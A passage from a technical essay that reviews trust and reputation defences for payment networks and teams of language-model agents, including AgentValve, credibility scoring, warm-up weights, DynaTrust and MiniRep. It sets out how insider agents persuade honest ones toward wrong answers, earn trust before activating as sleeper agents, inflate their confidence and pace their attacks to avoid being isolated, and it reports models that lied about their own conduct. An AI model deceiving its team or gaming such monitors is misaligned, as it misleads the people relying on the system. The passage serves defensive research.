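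The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers A already pays. Suppose L is one of them and A has paid it $5. L creates 100 fake customers, each of which pays $5 to L and $5 to L's accomplice. L's side keeps all the money except about $3.40 in transaction fees. The accomplice's summed and amplified ratings would both be $500. Its maximum-flow rating would be $5, the amount A paid L. Maximum flow is therefore the only rule that still limits a trusted insider, although it is the worst at ranking.

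### AgentValve: a limit on the money at risk

*AgentValve* applies the limit to payments instead of rankings. Every link has a capacity in money, and a payment goes through only if routes from buyer to seller have enough spare capacity to cover it. The payment then reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback.

Suppose the link from A to W1 has a capacity of 10, the link from W1 to B has a capacity of 8, and A pays B 5. The payment reserves 5 on each link. If A is satisfied, the reserved 5 becomes available again and A gains a direct link to B with a capacity of 5. If A gives neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, the 5 becomes available again but A gains no new link. If A reports a failure, both links permanently lose 5 of capacity, so A also relies less on W1, which vouched for B.

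The reserve closes the gap Stannat and colleagues found in maximum flow. If honest agents extend only 2 to L's group, all its members together can have at most 2 in unresolved payments, because a payment to one fake uses capacity the others would need. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, honest buyers' exposure stayed at the capacity of the links into the group. Two policies that relied on global totals, one of positive ratings and one of trade, allowed 10,000 times as much exposure. The result follows from the arithmetic, so the tests mainly confirm that the program implements the rule.

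Newcomers get their first links from agents called TrustRoots, which have the same role as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers and which the design assumes are honest. A new provider pays a non-refundable fee and receives link capacity equal to the fee. A cheat that pays $5 to join can therefore expose others to a loss of at most $5 through that link, so whitewashing brings little profit. Honest newcomers also have to pay the fee.

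The caution also blocks many legitimate payments. On a network of 1,055 agents derived from Ethereum transactions, 44% of sampled payments were impossible because no route through the links could carry them. With the most generous limits on routes, half the payments went through. On denser artificial networks of up to 8,192 agents, nearly all did. A payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees, while the median x402 payment is one cent.

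Letting feedback destroy capacity also makes slander effective again. L can buy something from W1 and praise it, which creates a link from L to W1, then buy from B through W1 and report a failure. If the second purchase is worth 8, the report removes W1's link to B, and A can no longer pay B by that route. L has to pay for both purchases, and AgentValve limits the damage in proportion to what L pays honest agents. But the limit rises with the permitted route length, and at 16 links one dollar could destroy up to $15 of honest capacity. In the network derived from Ethereum, the average damage peaked at about $3.60 per dollar, with routes of eight links. A refund would make the attack cheaper still, because it returns L's money without removing the link that the purchase created.

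The limit also caps exposure only at any one time. If A discovers a bad translation after the feedback deadline, the system has already treated A's silence as neutral and released the capacity, so L's group can cheat A again by the same route. A longer deadline would give A more time to notice, but would tie up capacity that honest payments need.

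## Trust scores in teams of language-model agents

AgentValve limits what an agent can lose on a payment. In a team of language-model agents, the loss usually comes earlier, when the members settle on a wrong answer. In multi-agent debate, a common arrangement, each member drafts an answer to the same question, reads the others' reasoning and revises its own. A vote or a coordinating model then picks the team's answer. Testimony in such a team is prose, so L can argue for a false claim as well as add a false (2, 8) to a total, and its argument may lead the honest witnesses to change their reports.

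### A lie that changes the other reports

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, described this process with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an equation that sociologists use for how people in a group revise their opinions. If $s_i$ is the opinion agent *i* started with and $b_i(t)$ is its opinion after round *t*, then

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

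Here γ is how firmly the agent holds to its starting opinion, α is how slowly it changes its current one, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention it gives to agent *j*.

Suppose A asks its four witnesses to discuss B's success rate before they report. They start from the rates in their original reports, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2. The three honest witnesses have γ = 0.2 and α = 0 and attend equally to all four opinions, including their own, while L stays at 0.2. After one round, the honest witnesses are at 0.68, 0.66 and 0.70, and they eventually settle at 0.50, 0.48 and 0.52. The average of all four falls from 0.65 to 0.425, and the median falls from 0.75 to 0.49. Taking the median protected A from L when the reports were independent, but it no longer does once L has talked to the other witnesses.

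If the honest witnesses had no attachment to their starting opinions (γ = 0), all of them would end at 0.2. Abedini and colleagues note that a single agent that never changes its opinion will eventually convert every agreeable agent it is connected to, however little weight they give it. Adding honest members reduces L's influence on the final average, which is 62% in the team of four and would be 42% in a team of eight.

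The language models do not calculate any of this. Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation afterwards to the opinions that agents stated over ten rounds of discussion, and it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the task. They told the insider to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. On questions the team got right without an insider, they counted how often honest agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In teams of six, this happened 33% of the time when everyone could talk to everyone, 65% when the insider was the hub through which all messages passed, and 24% when another agent was the hub.

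A skilled persuader does more damage. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one trained insider cut the honest agents' accuracy in debate from 69% to 25%. Adversarially training the honest agents restored their accuracy to 69% under the same attack.

Honest agents can also make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. Suppose three honest agents each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence. Shafer described the same problem with two witnesses who both mistake a dog for a burglar, and it matters more here because every agent may run on the same model. The four defences below differ mainly in where they get their information about which agents were right.

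### Credibility scores from a judge model

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a score that starts at 0.5. After every question, the team receives a reward *r* between −1 and 1 for the quality of its answer, and each agent's score changes in proportion to its contribution:

$$\text{score}_i \leftarrow \text{score}_i \times (1 + \eta \, c_i \, r)$$

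The contribution $c_i$ measures how much agent *i* influenced the answer, and η is a learning rate. A coordinating model receives the scores along with the answers when it writes the team's reply.

This resembles the weighted-majority updating in Yu and Singh's model, with two changes. A score can rise again, and the system assigns reward or blame to the team first, then divides it among the members. Suppose L persuades the team to give a wrong answer, so *r* is −1, and L has a contribution of 1/2 while the honest witnesses have 1/6 each. With η = 0.5, L's score falls to 0.375 and the others fall to 0.46. After five such wrong answers, L is at 0.12 and the honest witnesses are at 0.32. L loses influence relative to the others, but the system also penalizes them for having been persuaded.

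A stronger language model acts as the judge and provides the truth signal by scoring the final answer. When agents talk to one another, the judge also reads the conversation and estimates each agent's contribution. When they don't, the system can instead use Shapley values, which average how much the reward changes when an agent's answer is added to each possible subset of the others. With Shapley values, the printed formula has a sign problem like the one in Marsh's rule. If a liar turns a right answer into a wrong one, its contribution and the reward are both negative, so their product is positive and raises the liar's score. The liars' scores fell in the experiments, so the program presumably handles the sign differently.

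In the main experiments, each team had two honest agents and three instructed to insert subtle errors. All five ran on the same small open model (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B), and the judge was GPT-4o mini. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores raised the Qwen team's accuracy from 65% to 75.5%. On a set of mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with the scores stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversarial, while methods without scores never exceeded 24%.

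Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, at 6 to 30 percentage points, but their detailed results include a gain of 51 points and a loss of 7. A plain majority vote also beat the credibility scores on GSM8K, although three of the five voters were adversaries. The adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, either to hide or because the honest agents had convinced them. Insiders that stop lying are weak opponents, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the scores work against one that persists.

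A judge that scores wrongly does more harm than having no judge. When Llama 3.2 (3B) replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54% for the Qwen team, which had been the most accurate there. On 50 programming tasks that GPT-4o mini could not judge reliably, the scored team solved 12% to 16%, while a single agent answering before any discussion solved 32%. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving the judge the task might then be more effective. No judge could help A, because nothing in the conversation shows how B actually performs.

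### Trust weights earned on warm-up questions

Abedini and colleagues use questions with known answers instead of a judge. The owner of the system gives each agent ten warm-up questions and squares the share it gets right:

$$w_j = (\text{accuracy}_j)^2$$

An agent with 80% accuracy gets a weight of 0.64, and one with 50% gets 0.25. The system writes these weights into the prompts next to each incoming message. Every agent has instructions to rank its peers by weight and add up the weights behind each option instead of counting votes. The agents never see the weights that others give them.

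This weight is the square of the ratio *h*/*n* that Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos used in 2000. Ten questions are a small sample. An agent that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of getting all ten right, which gives it a weight of 1, and about a one-in-eight chance of getting six or fewer right, which gives it a weight of at most 0.36.

The warm-up works against an insider that also lies during it. If L gets every question wrong, its weight is 0, and the honest witnesses in the earlier example stay close to 0.8. But the questions test whether L can answer correctly, and L has no reason to fail them. If L gets all ten right while the others get eight each, its weight is 1 and theirs are 0.64. L then receives 34% of their attention instead of 25%, and pulls their estimates of B down to about 0.45, lower than without weights.

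Language models reacted far more strongly than this arithmetic suggests. The table shows how often the insider led honest agents to change a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over the three ways of connecting the agents and two question sets, one on common sense and one on choosing software tools.

| Model | No weights | Warm-up weights, insider always lies | Warm-up weights, insider honest during warm-up | Warm-up plus random checks, insider honest during warm-up |
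|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

GPT-OSS was the hardest model to mislead without trust weights, but the easiest once the insider had earned a high weight. The agents apparently followed the instruction to trust highly weighted peers instead of using their own caution. This is a camouflage attack, the kind that defeated TRAVOS in the 2012 testbed, and here the insider needed only ten honest answers to set it up.

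The owner can counter this by continuing to check the agents. In the last column, the system also tests agents on a random 20% of the real questions, whose answers the owner knows, and adjusts the weights after each check. The insider cannot predict which questions will be checked. The checks undid most of the damage, but for three of the five models the insider still succeeded more often than against a team with no weights. Random checks without a warm-up, with every agent starting at 0.5, also worked against an insider that always lied, except with MiniMax, where the insider's success rate rose from 10% to 16%.

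The scheme assumes an owner who already knows some of the answers. That is reasonable for a company testing its own agents, but not for A, which is asking about B because it doesn't know. Each check also looks only at an agent's first answer, before the discussion starts, so L could answer correctly and then argue for something else without losing any weight. Abedini and colleagues mention a related gap, in which an attacker targets only decisions the warm-up does not cover, and leave it open.

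### DynaTrust: isolate the agent and start a clean copy

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed *DynaTrust* to defend against what they call sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger activates them. It looks for messages that seem dangerous and does not try to determine whether an answer is right.

Each message between agents first goes to an auditor, a small language model that sorts it as harmless, doubtful or harmful. Harmless messages pass. For the rest, the system picks a jury of trusted agents whose roles fit the subject. Each juror *j* gives a risk score, which counts as a vote $D_j$ = 1 if it exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, and states its confidence $C_j$. With $T_j$ as the juror's own trust score, the message's risk is

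$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\sum_j T_j C_j D_j}{\sum_j T_j C_j}$$

The jurors report their own confidence, so an insider on the jury can easily gain influence by overstating its own. If all three jurors are equally trusted, and L reports a confidence of 1 while the two honest jurors each report 0.5, L's vote counts as much as theirs combined.

The sender's trust then changes by a version of the beta reputation system that counts bad behaviour more heavily than good:

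$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \omega r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \omega \Psi (1-r), \qquad T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The outcome *r* is 1 for a safe message and 0 for an unsafe one, ω is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ is a penalty well above 1. When trust in an agent falls below 0.3, the system cuts that agent's connections and starts a replica with the same role, an empty memory and a clean record.

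In one run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper's trust score dropped at each attack and partly recovered in between. It fell to 0.226 at turn 69, when the system isolated the sleeper. The replica's score reached about 0.95 within three turns, and another attack at turn 89 was blocked.

The harsher penalty makes trust harder to regain after misbehaving, but Salehi-Abari and White's objection to the beta system still applies. With ω = 1, an agent that wants to keep its trust at 0.8 needs 4Ψ safe messages after each unsafe one, however many unsafe messages it has already sent. If one message in six is unsafe, trust tends towards 5/(5 + Ψ), which is above 0.3 unless Ψ exceeds about 11.7. A sleeper that knows the penalty can therefore attack at a steady rate indefinitely, although the auditor and the jury may still block individual messages.

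Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust in four frameworks for building agent teams, each with five models. They mixed programming tasks with triggers for harmful behaviour in a ratio of five to one.

| Method | Attacks blocked | Tasks completed | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolating an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

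The figures for blocked attacks exclude the 7% or so of attacks that the models refused on their own. AgentShield, an earlier defence that audits messages without keeping a history, blocked 48.7%. DynaTrust improves on immediate isolation by tolerating an occasional mistake, so the team keeps working.

Most of DynaTrust's protection comes from parts other than the trust history. Without the trust updates, it blocked 75% to 88% of attacks. Adding them raised this by about 5 to 21 percentage points and reduced false alarms. The auditor alone blocked fewer than 10% of attacks, and the jury alone blocked 28% to 50%, with false-alarm rates as high as 22%.

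The auditor's job was comparatively easy in these tests because the attacks were harmful instructions and code. L instead tells A, falsely, that B fails most of its jobs and that A should choose someone else. An auditor that screens for danger would have no reason to stop this message, and L's trust would rise with every such lie that passed. If the auditor and jury wrongly penalise an honest agent, it loses trust until the system replaces it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could also dominate the jury in its speciality.

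Starting a clean copy of an agent is a new remedy, since none of the earlier trust models could repair an agent. It works if the fault lies in the agent's memory. If the trigger is in the language model itself, a copy that runs on the same model has it too but starts with a clean record, so the system has in effect whitewashed the agent. The remedy also requires one operator that controls every agent. In an open system, A can stop dealing with L but can't replace L with a clean copy.

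### MiniRep: checking the current answer as well as the record

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) addresses the sleeper's advantage more directly, by judging an agent's current proposal before taking its reputation into account. It was built for the final stage of a debate, where the system combines the agents' answers into one.

A version of their example shows the difficulty. Ten agents work out the centre of a circle. Seven give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three insiders answer (3, 1). If the insiders have earned weights of 0.9 through earlier honest work and the others have weights of 0.3, the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 2.7 to 2.1. MiniRep is designed to prevent this in three steps.

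1. It scores the current proposals. The quality score combines how far a proposal agrees with the others with the verdict of a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) that estimates whether the answer is correct. A separate small network looks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions, and the system can block a proposal outright.
2. It adjusts each agent's historical weight by these scores, limits the total weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, and selects seven of the ten for the weighted vote.
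3. Once the answer is final, it updates the records. Each agent has a long-term record, which starts with the equivalent of 12 earlier tasks, and a short-term one that moves at two speeds, 30% and 8% of the gap. A proposal that the detectors flag also costs the agent influence over the next three tasks.

In the example, halving the insiders' weights in the second step would change the vote to 2.1 against 1.35, and the correct answer would win.

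Zhang and colleagues credit the beta reputation system for their long-term record and TrustGuard for their quick reaction to recent misconduct. Their limit on agents that share a model applies the same reasoning as Xiong and colleagues' proposal to group the witnesses on ERC-8004 by who funded them.

MiniRep has no access to the correct answers, so it estimates truth from the other agents' agreement and the small model's assessment. Either one can compensate when the other is wrong. But if most honest agents make the same mistake and the small model misses it, the system treats the agent that was right as the outlier and lowers its reputation. Whitby and colleagues' majority filter has the same weakness, but here agents may also agree because they run on the same model. The limit on each model's share is meant to prevent that, but it depends on correct information about which model each agent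 runs on, so an insider that could misreport its model would escape the limit.

The limit could also hurt A. Suppose W1, W2 and W3 run on the same model, while L and two accomplices run on three other models. MiniRep would treat the three liars as independent and the honest witnesses as close to a single source, although each honest witness has seen different jobs of B's. Discounting agents that share a model is reasonable in a debate, where everyone works from the same information, but not when witnesses report what they have seen for themselves.

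The experiments used ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of seven kinds of attack, four mixtures of strong and weak models, and four choices of which agents to corrupt, for 112 conditions per dataset. In each column, the table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, which include an unweighted majority vote, the beta system and EigenTrust.

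| Task and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming, tasks solved | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

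MiniRep is clearly better in mathematics, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. Elsewhere the differences are small, and MiniRep is sometimes better and sometimes worse. Its advantage in mathematics is about as large without an attack (7.5 points) as with one (7.6 points), so much of it may come from picking good answers rather than resisting liars. That would make sense if the small model is good at checking mathematics.

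On programming tasks with seven strong and three weak agents, MiniRep came first in five of eight conditions and tied in two against insiders that built a reputation before attacking. It won by one to three tasks out of 100. In the main tests the agents never debated, and every method combined the same stored first drafts. The results therefore show how well MiniRep combines answers when some are false, but not how it performs after an insider has persuaded the others. Its agreement score could then favour the insider, because the honest agents would be repeating the insider's claim.

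### Gossip between agents

Agents without a coordinator can warn one another instead. In RepuNet, a system by Ren and colleagues, language-model agents form reputations from their own dealings and from gossip, then choose whom to deal with. The system kept cooperation from collapsing in the researchers' simulations. Zhu, Lin and colleagues object in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) that such work begins with some altruistic agents, so it doesn't show whether selfish ones would cooperate.

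The ALIGN system gives every agent the goal of maximising its own long-term gain. In the main test, the agents play a donation game in which one agent can pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. No two agents meet twice, so they cannot return favours directly. After each game, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Each donor is the recipient in its next game, by which time other agents have read its last partner's message.

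Without gossip, a selfish agent has no reason to give. With truthful gossip, refusing saves the agent *c* now but may lose it *b* in the next round, so giving is the better choice if the agent values the next round at least *c*/*b* as much as the present one. If a gift takes 1 from the giver and is worth 5 to the recipient, that threshold is 20%. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium, because gossip has no effect if everyone ignores it.

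Without gossip, six of the eight models that Zhu and colleagues tested never gave anything, and the most generous, GPT-4o mini, gave 36% of the time. With gossip, the models gave between 60% and 100% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode went from never giving to always giving. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents could post only a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Even when 1 had an agreed positive meaning, several models cooperated less than they did with ALIGN's written gossip. Prose is therefore useful for more than persuasion, because agents can use it to explain why another agent deserves its reputation.

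In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied gossip among reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error and don't use language. Each agent rates what it sees others do and averages its ratings with those of its neighbours. The ratings are honest, and how far they spread affects how much the agents cooperate. Repeated averaging also gives a stubborn liar influence in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but these agents keep adding new observations, which would work against a lie.

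Zhu and colleagues tested false gossip by adding two colluders that never gave, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and gave the colluders less. In another test, donors could lie about their own conduct. The strong reasoning models mostly stayed cooperative and honest, while weaker models sometimes refused to give but said they had given, which lowered their own long-term earnings.

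The colluders were easier to expose than L would be. They refused to give in every game, so each partner saw this directly and had reason to doubt what they wrote. L does its own jobs well and lies only about B. The experiment also compared the average gain of all regular agents with that of the colluders, and this comparison could look good even if one slandered agent had lost most of its partners. Finally, A can't check gossip against experience when it first hears about B, because it has no experience with B yet.
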